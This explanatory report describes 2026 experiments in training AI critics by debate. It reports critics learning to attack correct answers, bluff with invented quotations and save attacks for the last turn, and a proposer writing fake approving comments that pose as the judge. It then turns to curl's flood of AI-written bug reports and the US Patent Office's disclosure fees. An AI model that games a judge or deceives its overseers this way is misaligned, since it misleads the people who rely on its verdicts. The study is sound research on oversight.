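In 2026, two teams used reinforcement learning to train AI critics to win an AI judge's verdict. Both critics learned to attack correct answers. In one experiment, the judge rejected more and more correct answers as training went on. In the other, limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer stopped it from dominating, but it still raised spurious and marginal objections.

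### How the training works

Both teams used the same basic design. The judge, usually a weaker model, reads the proposer's answer and the critic's attack on it, then decides whether the answer is correct. This verdict determines both advisers' rewards, and one adviser's gain is the other's loss. After each batch of debates, training makes the advisers more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Both advisers start from the same language model, and the judge does not change during training.

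The researchers have the correct answers, which the judge never sees, so they can measure separately how often the proposer is right and how often the judge's verdict is right. Either rate can improve while the other gets worse.

After training, the developers keep only the proposer's first answer to each question and discard the rest of the debate. Kenton and colleagues, who ran one of the experiments at Google DeepMind, say they therefore mostly don't care what the critic does, as long as it makes the proposer's answers correct and well behaved. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie. But the traveller reads the objections and acts on her verdict, so a critic that talks her out of a good trip harms her even if it leads the proposer to plan better trips in future.

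People could hardly judge enough debates for this kind of training. A run of 100 steps in the smaller experiment involved 51,200 debates. A person who spent half an hour on each would need nearly 13 years of full-time work to judge them all. Kenton and colleagues expect that people will instead design the rules of debate and audit the results, while AI judges give the verdicts.

### Harsh objections and a late attack

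The smaller experiment, from July 2026, used competition mathematics questions from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection. The advisers were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. The researchers also ran the experiment with the Qwen model as the judge.

The researchers tried two forms of debate. In the shorter one, the judge decided after one answer and one critique. In the longer one, the proposer replied to the critique and the critic then had the last word. For comparison, they trained one proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and another on the correct answers.

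With the Llama judge, the proposer became more accurate in both forms of debate than it did without a critic, but less accurate than when it learned from the correct answers. With the Qwen judge, all the proposers did about equally well. That judge could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could add little.

However, in the longer debates the Llama judge became much less accurate after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more correct answers. The Qwen judge's accuracy also fell, but more slowly and by less.

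When the researchers read the debates, they found that the critic had learned to condemn every answer in harsh, emotive language, claiming, for example, that a solution was incomplete and fell short of a proof. In the longer debates, it also learned to say at first that the answer appeared correct, and then call it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The critic did this in only one or two messages of at most 768 tokens each (roughly 500 to 600 words), so it did not need to flood the judge with text. The tone of an objection can evidently overwhelm a weak judge, as can the number of objections.

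The researchers blamed the rules of the debate more than the particular models. The critic always gained by persuading the judge that the answer was wrong and never gained by being honest. It also spoke last in both forms of debate. They suggested two changes:

- a large penalty for the critic if the proposer can show that an objection is spurious
- simultaneous final statements, so that neither adviser can wait for the other to finish and then attack.

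They had not tested either change when they published, and they did not know whether such changes would make the protocol reliable or just lead the critic to subtler tricks.

The penalty would apply only to bad objections and would grow with their number. But someone would have to decide whether the proposer had shown an objection to be spurious, and a judge that believed the objection might not believe the rebuttal. Simultaneous statements would be simpler to enforce. They would stop the critic from waiting until the proposer had finished before attacking, but would not give it a reason to be honest.

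The experiment was small, and its main results came from one random seed. The researchers had also worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the proposer without a critic. They presented the results as an illustration of what such training can look like.

### Why answers can improve while verdicts get worse

The proposer learned mathematics even though its judge was getting worse at marking it, because training compares several attempts at the same question and favours those that score above their average.

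Suppose a fraction *q* of the attempts are correct. The judge accepts a correct attempt with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*. The average reward is then *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, so a correct attempt beats the average by

(1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*).

Training therefore pushes the proposer towards correct answers whenever *a* is greater than *b*, even if both are low. If half the attempts are correct, a correct attempt has an advantage of 7.5 percentage points whether the judge accepts 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, or 95% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones.

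These judges would be very different for the traveller. With the acceptance rates of 20% and 5%, she would turn down four out of five good trips. A critic could therefore work well in training and still be the wrong one to put in front of a person.

The training itself fails if the critic wins too often. When the judge rejects almost everything, *a* and *b* are both close to zero and the proposer has little to learn from. This may be part of what went wrong in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without a word limit, where the critic won almost every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

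### A limit of 50, 100 or 150 words

For their main experiment, Kenton and colleagues used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for secondary-school students. The advisers were versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the problems set aside for testing. The advisers solved slightly fewer at first but soon solved more.

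The instructions gave the critic a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. Unlike OpenAI's recursion payments, this penalty did not affect a critic that stayed within the limit. The limit applied only to the text that the judge saw, so the critic could reason privately at any length.

The table shows the proposer's highest accuracy on the test problems.

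| What the proposer learned from | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge's verdicts, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge's verdicts, critic with a word limit | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between learning from the judge alone and learning from the correct answers, a gain of only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate was better, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

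They consider what happened after the peak more important. Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy fell as training continued, while its rewards from the judge kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer. This would be valuable on questions whose answers nobody knows, because developers could not tell when to stop training.

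Without a critic, the proposer learned to write comments posing as the judge or an opponent who approved of the answer. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the same period and became more superficial. With a critic present, the proposer had stopped writing such comments by late in training, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed.

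The critic often pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, but it also complained about trivial ambiguities in a problem, such as whether a number was meant to be real or complex. These complaints sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

Under one version of its instructions, the critic had to confirm that an answer was correct if it found no important mistake. Early in training, the critic often conceded. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic instructed never to concede. Asking a critic to raise only important objections may therefore have little lasting effect if its reward favours raising unimportant ones. The word limit was more likely to keep working because the critic lost reward for breaking it.

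With a 100-word limit, the critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and the proposer after about 40%. Kenton and colleagues tested this by pitting earlier versions of each adviser against later versions of the other. They saw no sign of a cycle in which each adviser kept learning to counter the other's latest trick.

### Which limit works best

There is little evidence on whether a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words is best. Kenton and colleagues say that training went similarly under all three limits and reached similar peak accuracy, but they combined the runs and did not publish separate figures. They noticed that the critic became more aggressive at 150 words, used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable even then.

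They report training with a 150-word limit and with no limit, but nothing in between, so it is unclear at what length training would become unstable. The July experiment suggests that a few hundred words may be too many for a weak judge, although it differed in several other ways. For example, Kenton and colleagues point out that the advisers in that experiment could already solve most of the problems and had little room to reason.

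Limits on length do not help every adviser. In another test without a critic, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to write its solution in numbered steps, each with a character limit. They hoped short steps would be easier to check, but the proposer's accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than without the limits. The researchers suspect that following the format distracted the model from the mathematics.

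Limiting the critic probably makes more sense than limiting the proposer, because the critic starts with an advantage. It can choose its attack after seeing the finished answer, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack. Kenton and colleagues see some benefit in this, since it forces the proposer to write a very convincing solution. They are less happy with the style of the attacks, which included capital letters and claims of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws.

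Kenton and colleagues also worry that the 150-word limit prevents some good objections. A critic may need more space to explain a subtle mistake to a judge that did not notice it. Without that explanation, the judge may accept a wrong answer and the proposer will learn to repeat the mistake. The researchers did not measure how often this happened, but they would like to find a less restrictive way to control the critic.

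### What fits into a hundred words

Some mistakes take very few words to explain. In one debate that Kenton and colleagues published, the problem was to find the smallest possible value of an expression. The proposer calculated it from a number that the variables could never produce. The critic explained this in about 70 words, and the judge correctly rejected the answer.

In another debate, the proposer had correctly found when three logarithms form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. The critic announced a single decisive error but then made three complaints in fewer than 100 words. It said the proposer had used a rule outside the conditions it had stated, mishandled a special case, and not shown that there were no other solutions. None of this affected the answer, and the judge accepted it.

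This critic was instructed to raise one objection but raised three while staying within its word limit. Only the number of words directly affected its reward. If the traveller's critic could state an objection in ten words, a 150-word limit would allow fifteen. Checking them at six minutes each would take her an hour and a half, three times as long as she has.

A 50-word limit would hold her critic to about five short objections, which she could just manage. But a useful warning about the passport might need all 50 words to say when the office will issue it, when the flight leaves and why the expedited service is too slow. A limit on the number of objections would let the critic explain its best one properly, but without a limit on length it could use the extra room for rhetoric.

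A word limit also doesn't determine how much work an objection will cause, because a short, confident objection can take much longer to refute than to read. To dismiss the critic's three complaints about the logarithms, the judge wrote an evaluation of more than a thousand words, working through the same special case several times.

### A judge that could not check

Kenton and colleagues also tested a weakened judge. They stopped it from reasoning before it answered and told it to keep its response under fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself.

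The critic now mainly bluffed, making up quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Its valid objections were nearly always about a number or symbol that the proposer had copied wrongly. The judge was easily swayed. The critic's word limit was the same as in the main experiment, so the limit evidently worked as well as it did there partly because that judge could check what the critic wrote.

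With the weakened judge, the verdicts and the proposer's accuracy held up best when the proposer could reply to the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. The reply brought the proposer's accuracy almost up to the level it had reached with the normal judge and a single critique. A reply had no benefit in preliminary runs with the normal judge.

In one debate with the weakened judge, the proposer had correctly solved a problem about two numbers *x* and *y* for which *x*ʸ = *y*ˣ. The critic asked the judge to look very carefully at one derivative in the solution, without identifying an error. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution. Without that reply, a judge with limited attention might have spent it checking a correct step.

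A request like this isn't always dishonest. One version of the critic's instructions told it to make one when it could not find an error, since it might have missed one. The critic that is sure one of 300 prices is wrong could use the same kind of request to direct the traveller to the part of the budget it trusts least. But a critic with no doubts can make the request too.

The proposer also began to use capital letters in its replies and to accuse the critic of misrepresenting it. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had heard from both sides.

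Kenton and colleagues then told both advisers to mislead the weakened judge. The proposer soon ignored this instruction, probably because it was easier to win by solving the problem. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them as real. The verdicts were worse than with an ordinary critic, but the proposer reached about the same accuracy. As in the July experiment, spurious objections harmed the verdicts more than the proposer's training.

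A critic may also fail to persuade the judge even when it can recognise a bad plan and no other objections compete with its warning for the judge's attention. In a further test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train critics on solutions from a proposer that was held fixed. A critic rewarded for judging solutions correctly itself became good at telling right ones from wrong ones, but a critic rewarded for leading the normal AI judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's decisions were too erratic to learn from or that it changed its verdict too rarely.

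### When one critique is enough

A strict cap would do little harm if one short critique gave the judge all the help it needed. Elasky and colleagues found some support for this in tests on programming and logic problems. Without training the advisers, they compared full debates, in which both advisers made two rounds of speeches, with a shorter version in which the judge saw only the answer and the critic's first statement.

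In the three pairings of models where a critic helped, the shorter version worked just as well, with the judge giving the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases. More text in favour of the answer did not replace the critic. On programming problems, two proposers arguing separately for their answers helped the judge no more than a proposer and a critic did.

The critic was most useful for exposing wrong answers. In those three pairings, it reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making the judge reject many more correct ones. When the critic was mistaken, it had usually approved a wrong answer rather than invented a flaw. The trained critics behaved very differently, and the difference in incentives probably explains much of this. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the proposer, and it had not been rewarded in training for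 attacking.

The judge still had to check what the critic wrote. Elasky and colleagues reviewed debates that ended in a correct verdict and noted how often the judge worked something out for itself instead of summarising the advisers.

| Advisers and judge | Answer only | One critique | Full debate | Critic helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 97% | 98% | Yes |
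| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 100% | 91% | Yes |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 16% | 31% | No |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 61% | 25% | 53% | No |

The two judges in the bottom rows checked even less after one critique than after a full debate, so giving a judge less to read does not necessarily make it more careful. The programming figures come from a sample of the debates and could be somewhat inaccurate, but the drop in checking after a critique is large.

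Elasky and colleagues suggest testing whether a critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge will verify the critic's claims, before using the critic. A developer who caps the number of objections could use the same test to see whether the judge spends the time the cap saves on checking. The rule is still a hypothesis because it is based on only five pairings.

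### When more rounds help

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, got a different result in 2026 when it put the proposer under pressure to win. For each question, its researchers generated 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 replies to each critique, and an AI judge scored the resulting debates. They did not train any models. To imitate a proposer that had learned to win, they selected the highest-scoring answer from a group of ten or twenty. They could select critiques and replies in the same way.

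The advisers were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions included programming problems, visual puzzles and mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

Without a critic, the answers the judge liked best on the programming problems were less often correct, because the pressure to win had selected answers that fooled the judge. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a reply from the proposer raised accuracy further. Critics and replies also helped with the visual puzzles. Giving the proposer the same amount of extra text to think in did not produce as large a gain on either kind of problem.

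The Lean proofs were an exception. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking, but letting the proposer reply made it more likely to win and less accurate. Extra thinking helped more than debate did. Another round of argument therefore can't replace competence at the task, and it can let a proposer persuade the judge to accept a bad proof.

Differences between the studies may explain why Elasky and colleagues found that one critique is enough. Their proposer was not under pressure to fool the judge, so a reply may have had less to correct. Their judges could also reason before deciding, while Arcadia Alignment's main judge had to answer yes or no immediately. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge was in a similar position, and it also benefited from a reply. But the lack of reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. When Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason about the programming problems, the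 results changed little, except that the proposer did better without a critic.

Who gets the extra turn probably matters too. In the July experiment, the critic had the last word and learned to save its attack until then. In the longer debates run by Kenton and colleagues and by Arcadia Alignment, the proposer had the last word and could use it to expose a bluff. A cap of one critique and one short reply would preserve this benefit and keep the exchange brief. The traveller would read a little more, but a reply pointing out the air conditioning in the hotel's photographs could save her a six-minute check.

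### Does the critic need training to win?

Arcadia Alignment found that selecting the most successful critiques made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy, compared with using a critic that simply followed its instructions. If this held for real training, developers might not have to reward a critic for winning, and the critic would have less reason to learn flooding or bluffing.

Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. In their preliminary runs, critics that did not learn during training produced results no better than having no critic.

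Reinforcement learning puts much more pressure on the proposer than choosing the best of ten or twenty answers does. A proposer that practises against the same critic for long enough may learn to get past it. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may become useful only once the proposer has begun to exploit an ordinary one. Its estimates were also too noisy to detect a small benefit.

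A stronger critic clearly helped on some programming problems because it could find a specific input on which the program gave the wrong result. In one problem, a program had to calculate how many steps a random walk takes on average to visit every point of a branching network. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the one example it was given.

The formula fails when the network is a centre with two points attached. The first step reaches one point and the second returns to the centre. Reaching the other point takes three more steps on average, so the correct total is five, but the formula gives six.

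In an ordinary critique, the critic tried this network but miscalculated the answer as six, so it concluded that the formula happened to work there. It tried several other cases without finding a clear failure, then insisted that the formula was almost certainly wrong anyway. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a more successful critique, the critic tried the same network and pointed out that the formula gave six when the true answer was four. This time the judge gave the program almost no chance of being correct.

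The successful critique was right that the formula failed, but the figure it gave was also wrong. The judge had to answer in one word, without working it out. A specific counterexample is easier to check than a general complaint, so it is a good use of limited attention, but it can also persuade a judge that never checks it.

Arcadia Alignment noticed that its critics often listed several supposed flaws, rejected them as mistaken, and only then found a real one. By that point, the judge was very suspicious of the critics. The researchers had told the programming critic to list only the one to three strongest flaws, but to save money they had not given it private space to think, so it had to test its ideas in front of the judge.

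In this way, even an honest critic can lead the judge to disregard a decisive objection. If the critic first complained wrongly about the air conditioning, the flight times and the hotel's address, the traveller might stop believing it before it mentioned the passport. Kenton and colleagues' arrangement avoids this problem because their critic could test any number of objections in private, and only what it showed the judge counted towards the limit.

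### Judges that do not get tired

All the judges in these experiments were AI models, and none of the experimenters measured how reading objections affects a person's attention. A model that stays fixed during training is as capable in its last debate as in its first, but a person who had written a thousand words to dismiss one bad objection would probably put less effort into the next.

None of the teams compared caps on the number of objections or reported how many their critics raised. Kenton and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that some limit on length can keep this kind of training stable, but much weaker evidence about how many objections a person should have to read.

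The tasks also had answers that a computer or an answer key could check. An AI judge that doubts an objection to a mathematical solution can redo the calculation, and the best judges here often did. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be much harder to recognise where correctness is a matter of judgment. If the critic uses its 150 words to convince the traveller that Bali has lost its charm, she can't look up the answer as she could look up when her passport will arrive.

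## How the curl project and the US Patent Office handle floods of submissions

Human readers get tired, and two institutions have had to protect theirs from too many submissions. The curl project maintains free software that transfers data over the internet and has roughly thirty billion installations. Outsiders report security flaws to a small team, which has to check them. At the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent, partly from documents the applicant has to disclose. The people reporting flaws to curl act as critics, and together they can flood the team. A patent applicant is more like a proposer that has to disclose facts against its own plan and can hide the important one among many others.

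### A bounty for security flaws

In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding security flaws. They sent their reports through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes, and earned money only if the curl team confirmed the flaw. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, counted 87 confirmed flaws and over $100,000 in rewards by the time the bounty ended, or about $1,150 per flaw. Another organisation, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the rewards, so curl mainly contributed its team's time.

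The share of reports that described a real vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, fell from a little over 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Halfway through that year, Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that about two reports arrived each week on average, though eight had arrived in the previous week. About a fifth of reports were what he called AI slop, such as detailed accounts of flaws that did not exist. The other reports had become worse too, and he suspected that AI had also written many of them, though less obviously.

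The security team had seven members. Three or four of them worked on each report, each spending half an hour to three hours, so one report took 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. If valid and invalid reports took equally long, the team spent 10 to 80 hours per valid report when 15% of reports were valid, and 30 to 240 hours when 5% were. Most of the team did not work on curl full time. Some might have had only three hours a week for it, which a single false report could use up.

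### Why paying only for valid flaws did not deter invalid reports

The bounty paid only for valid reports, but sending one that was probably invalid could still be worthwhile because it took so little effort. Suppose someone spends ten minutes getting an AI to write a report that has a 1% chance of being valid. At curl's average payment, the sender would earn $11.50 per report on average, or $69 an hour. The team would spend at least an hour and a half checking each one.

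A critic that earns a fee for each objection the judge upholds has the same incentive to include weak ones. Writing a plausible report once took skill and effort, which probably deterred many weak reports. Language models removed most of that work, but checking a report still takes about as long as it did before.

TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to invent problems in bad faith. Stenberg also complained of reporters who worked hard to present a small finding as critical but would not help fix it. Yet he thought many people who sent false reports sincerely believed they were helping. A reporter who overestimates the chance of being right will send weak reports even if each one carries a small cost.

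Bounties can't be the whole explanation, however. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid them, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Over the same four quarters, reports to curl rose sharply while reports to the others stayed flat or fell slightly. Stenberg still suspected that the reward was a large part of the problem, but he did not know why curl was affected more than the others.

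### Bans, lost reputation and a submission fee

The team first tried to deter people from sending bad reports. In May 2025, in a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Stenberg announced that every reporter would have to say whether they had used AI. Those who said yes could expect follow-up questions and would have to show that a person understood the report. The team would immediately ban anyone who sent slop. Stenberg said he would charge these reporters for the wasted time if he could.

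Neither the bans nor HackerOne's penalty worked well. HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation score when a project rejects a report as not applicable. The lower score matters to established researchers, but as Stenberg pointed out, a newcomer can open another account the following week. There were also so many reporters that banning one made little difference.

Several people suggested that curl charge a submission fee and refund it if the report was sound. At the average payment, a $12 deposit would have eliminated the expected profit on a report with a 1% chance of earning a bounty. Stenberg agreed that a fee would probably slow the flood considerably, but he thought it hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect one. In January 2026, Stenberg added that taking payments from many countries and handling disputed charges would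 create more work. A fee would also keep away some people who had found real flaws. He preferred to drop the bounty, though he accepted that curl might need a fee later.

### What happened after the payments ended

Stenberg (2026) announced the end of curl's bug bounty in *The curl bug-bounty ends on January 31, 2026*, a notice sent to the project's mailing list on 26 January 2026. The project also stopped taking reports through HackerOne and directed people to GitHub, the website that hosts its code.

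The number of reports dropped substantially, but nobody can tell how much of the drop came from ending the payments, because the project moved its reporting channel from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. Stenberg thought some senders might not have found the new channel yet. GitHub was also unsuitable for handling floods because the team could not publish rejected reports there, label them as slop or discuss them without the reporter seeing. On 1 March, curl returned to HackerOne but still paid no rewards.

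The flood then came back, but the reports were much better.

| Period | Reports received | Share that were real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Years before 2025 | 2024: about a quarter to a fifth of the rate in May 2026 | a little over 15% |
| First half of 2025 | about two a week | about 5% |
| 2026 | by May, more than one a day | about 15 to 16% by April |

The last figure comes from daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a post of the same name that Stenberg published in April 2026.

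The improvement probably owes more to better AI tools than to the end of the bounty. When someone asked what the project had done differently in March, Stenberg, writing as bagder, replied that it had changed nothing and that the tools had changed. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an informal poll in which people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend, though those projects had not all dropped a bounty when curl did.

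Ending the payments may still have kept some false reports away, but it clearly did not keep the total down for long. People evidently have other reasons to report flaws, such as public credit or a wish to help.

### A flood of accurate reports

By October, Stenberg was writing in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts that false reports were practically gone and that the new problem, many good reports, was much harder. By mid-November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the 87 the bounty had produced in almost seven years.

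Many of the other reports, about 43% of the 2026 total, described what the team calls "just a bug", a real mistake in the code that poses no meaningful security risk. As claims about security they are marginal objections, and rejecting them takes more judgment than dismissing a false claim about code that does not exist. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, told the project's mailing list that in one week in April the team confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release, then decided it was just a bug.

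Real vulnerabilities also create more work than false ones, because the team has to fix each one, find out when it entered the code and publish an explanation. In late May, Stenberg was spending almost all his days on reports. His wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time, and he worried about his teammates.

The team could not ignore the minor flaws. Most known vulnerabilities receive an entry in CVE, an international list, and a reporter can appeal if a project refuses to create one. One reporter appealed in February 2026 over a mistake that mattered only for web addresses beginning with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow. Stenberg had to explain the refusal to MITRE, the organisation handling the dispute, in February, May and June. MITRE agreed with him on 24 June, about four months after first contacting him and more than six months after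 curl had corrected the mistake. An appeal protects reporters from a careless judge, but it also lets a critic keep taking up the judge's time with an objection that has already failed.

In July, the curl project stopped accepting vulnerability reports so that its maintainers could rest. Only customers with paid support contracts could still get security help. Pausing reports for a month does little harm if they are all minor, but it would have delayed a serious one just as long.

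A report of a serious flaw did arrive on 15 September. A malicious server could use the flaw to run code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it, although the attack would have been extremely difficult in practice. The security team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it high severity, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. In May, Stenberg had noted that curl's most recent flaw of that severity dated from October 2023.

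This is some evidence that people can still notice a decisive objection in a flood of submissions. But the circumstances were favourable. The reporter, Luna Tong of Anthropic, wanted the team to notice the flaw and supplied a complete working demonstration of it. The report also came after the July break. We can't infer much from one success about how often a tired team would catch such a flaw, especially if the reporter wanted them to miss it.

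### Asking reporters to do more of the work

The curl project asks reporters to do work that makes their reports quicker to check, instead of charging them money. In a guide for reporters, Stenberg asked for a first paragraph, written by a person, that explains the flaw and its consequences in a few sentences. A reporter who can't write this paragraph doesn't understand the flaw well enough to report it. He also asked for a reproducer, a short program or script that triggers the flaw, so that the team doesn't have to write one itself.

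Both requests mainly burden people with weak reports, because reporters can usually demonstrate a real flaw but not an invented one. But Stenberg wrote in October that creating a reproducer, which used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work, now takes a prompt or two. Requiring a reproducer still filters out false claims, since the demonstration fails if the flaw does not exist. It does much less to filter out marginal ones, because a trivial bug can have a perfect reproducer.

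The opening paragraph addresses a different problem, the length of each report. AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves, even when the flaw is simple. A person who reads one clear paragraph first can decide how carefully to read the rest. A limit on the number of reports would not have helped with this, because a single objection can produce a flood of text.

### Sorting reports by severity

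From 26 October 2026, the curl project required reporters to post flaws they considered low or medium severity in its public issue tracker, where anyone could comment or propose a fix. Only flaws they considered high or critical would stay private on HackerOne. In recent years, the team had quickly judged more than 90% of reports to be below high severity, so the change would take most reports out of the private queue.

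Stenberg expected the rule to spread the work over more people, in effect giving curl more judges, but not to reduce the work for each report. The drawback is that attackers learn about minor flaws before users have a corrected version.

The rule relies on reporters to rate the severity of their own findings, and they often rate them too high. Stenberg wrote that researchers practically never understate a problem. A serious flaw is therefore unlikely to end up in the public list by mistake. Many minor ones may still arrive in the private queue with inflated ratings, but the team can send those back.

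AI systems also overstate their findings. In May, someone ran a version of Anthropic's Mythos model on curl's code, and its report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fifth was a bug but not a vulnerability.

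A much larger test began on 5 November, when OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that uses AI to check open-source code, reported 45 vulnerabilities in one email. The project had asked for the scan. Stenberg posted the findings one by one over several days to soften the impact on the team, which sorted them as follows.

| The team's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
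| Just a bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Following the advice in the last finding would have introduced the flaw it was meant to prevent. Still, 41 of the 45 findings pointed to something worth correcting. Forty of the 45 did not qualify as vulnerabilities, partly because the team had recently raised its standard for what counts as one.

The scanner had rated 44 of its findings low and one medium, so the team could see that nothing was urgent. But they couldn't use the ratings to pick out the 5 vulnerabilities from the 36 bugs, because nearly all the findings had the same label. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but thought curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. That would be a hard choice, because the same service had found September's serious flaw.

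### Long lists of documents at the Patent Office

In patent examination, by contrast, the adviser is the applicant, who would often prefer the examiner to find nothing that counts against the application. Applicants have a duty of candour and good faith towards the USPTO. To meet it, they submit an information disclosure statement, which lists earlier patents, articles and other documents that might show the invention is not new or not inventive enough.

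An applicant who is unsure whether a document matters has a reason to list it anyway. The duty to disclose therefore brings decisive documents to the examiner's attention, but it also adds other documents around them. In Persson's model, a seller who must disclose an unfavourable fact surrounds it with irrelevant ones to hide it. A cautious applicant can produce the same kind of list without meaning to hide anything.

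Patent lawyers associate the complaint about burying with a dispute over motorboats. Penn Yan Boats and a rival inventor, Donald Wollard, both held patents on boats with a tunnel in the bottom of the hull, which feeds water to a raised propeller so the boat can travel fast in shallow water. Penn Yan sued Wollard and his companies for infringement, and Wollard countersued. In *Penn Yan Boats, Inc. v. Sea Lark Boats, Inc.* (Mehrtens, 1972), a federal court in Florida found that Wollard had been the first to have the idea, make it work and apply for a patent.

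Wollard applied for his patent in May 1967 and received it in September 1969. Penn Yan's president, Robert Stuart, filed his first application in April 1968, and the USPTO granted his patent in June 1970. In the eight months before that decision, Wollard's published patent was about the most important document Stuart's examiner could have read. An applicant who placed such a document in the middle of a long list could claim to have disclosed it, but an examiner short of time could still miss it.

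Most applicants submit short lists of documents. According to USPTO figures in the National Law Review, about 77% of applications contain fewer than 25 documents from the applicant and 87% contain 50 or fewer. About 4% contain more than 200. The USPTO gives examiners roughly 80,000 extra hours a year for large lists. Sterne Kessler's *New Information Disclosure Statement Fees Apply to Reexamination and Reissue*, a law firm's summary of the rules, puts the annual cost of large lists at $10 million. It also quotes the USPTO's complaint that many large lists contain "clearly irrelevant, marginally relevant, or cumulative information".

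### A fee that grows with the list

In November 2024, the USPTO published new fees, including one for long disclosure lists. The fee took effect on 19 January 2025. The USPTO's *Quick Reference Guide to the Information Disclosure Statement (IDS) Size Fee* sets out the amounts, which depend on how many documents the applicant has listed since filing the application.

| Documents listed so far | Total fee |
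|---|---|
| 50 or fewer | none |
| 51 to 100 | $200 |
| 101 to 200 | $500 |
| More than 200 | $800 |

An applicant who reaches a higher tier pays only the difference. Someone who lists 51 documents, then 50 more, then another 100, pays $200, then $300, then $300. There are no discounts. A document listed twice normally counts as two, so repetition costs as much as new material. Documents submitted by other people don't count, so a rival cannot raise an applicant's fee.

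The applicant has to count the items on each list and state in writing which fee applies, if any. USPTO staff do not have to check the number. If the statement is missing, they put the list in the file, but the examiner does not consider it. This arrangement suits a rule meant to save the examiner's attention, because it uses very little of it.

The fee works better against flooding than against burying. An applicant can list up to 50 documents for free, which would cover a list like the traveller's, with the passport twenty-third of forty items. The fee is the same whether or not the documents are relevant, and applicants who pay it don't have to say which ones matter most. An honest applicant with 60 important documents pays the same $200 as one who pads a single important document with 59 useless ones. Curl's proposed deposit would have separated good submissions from bad ones by refunding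 the money for a sound report, but someone would have had to judge every submission.

The steps also create odd incentives. The fifty-first document costs $200 and the next 49 are free. After the two-hundred-and-first, an applicant can add a thousand more for free. Documents are counted separately for each application, so an applicant who files a continuing application, which builds on an earlier one, starts again from zero and pays only for documents listed in the new one.

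The $800 charge for 201 documents is about $4 per document. If the USPTO's figures of $10 million and 80,000 hours cover the same work, an examiner's hour costs about $125. At that rate, $800 pays for about six hours and 24 minutes, or less than two minutes per document. That may be enough time for a quick look through a long list, but hardly for a careful reading.

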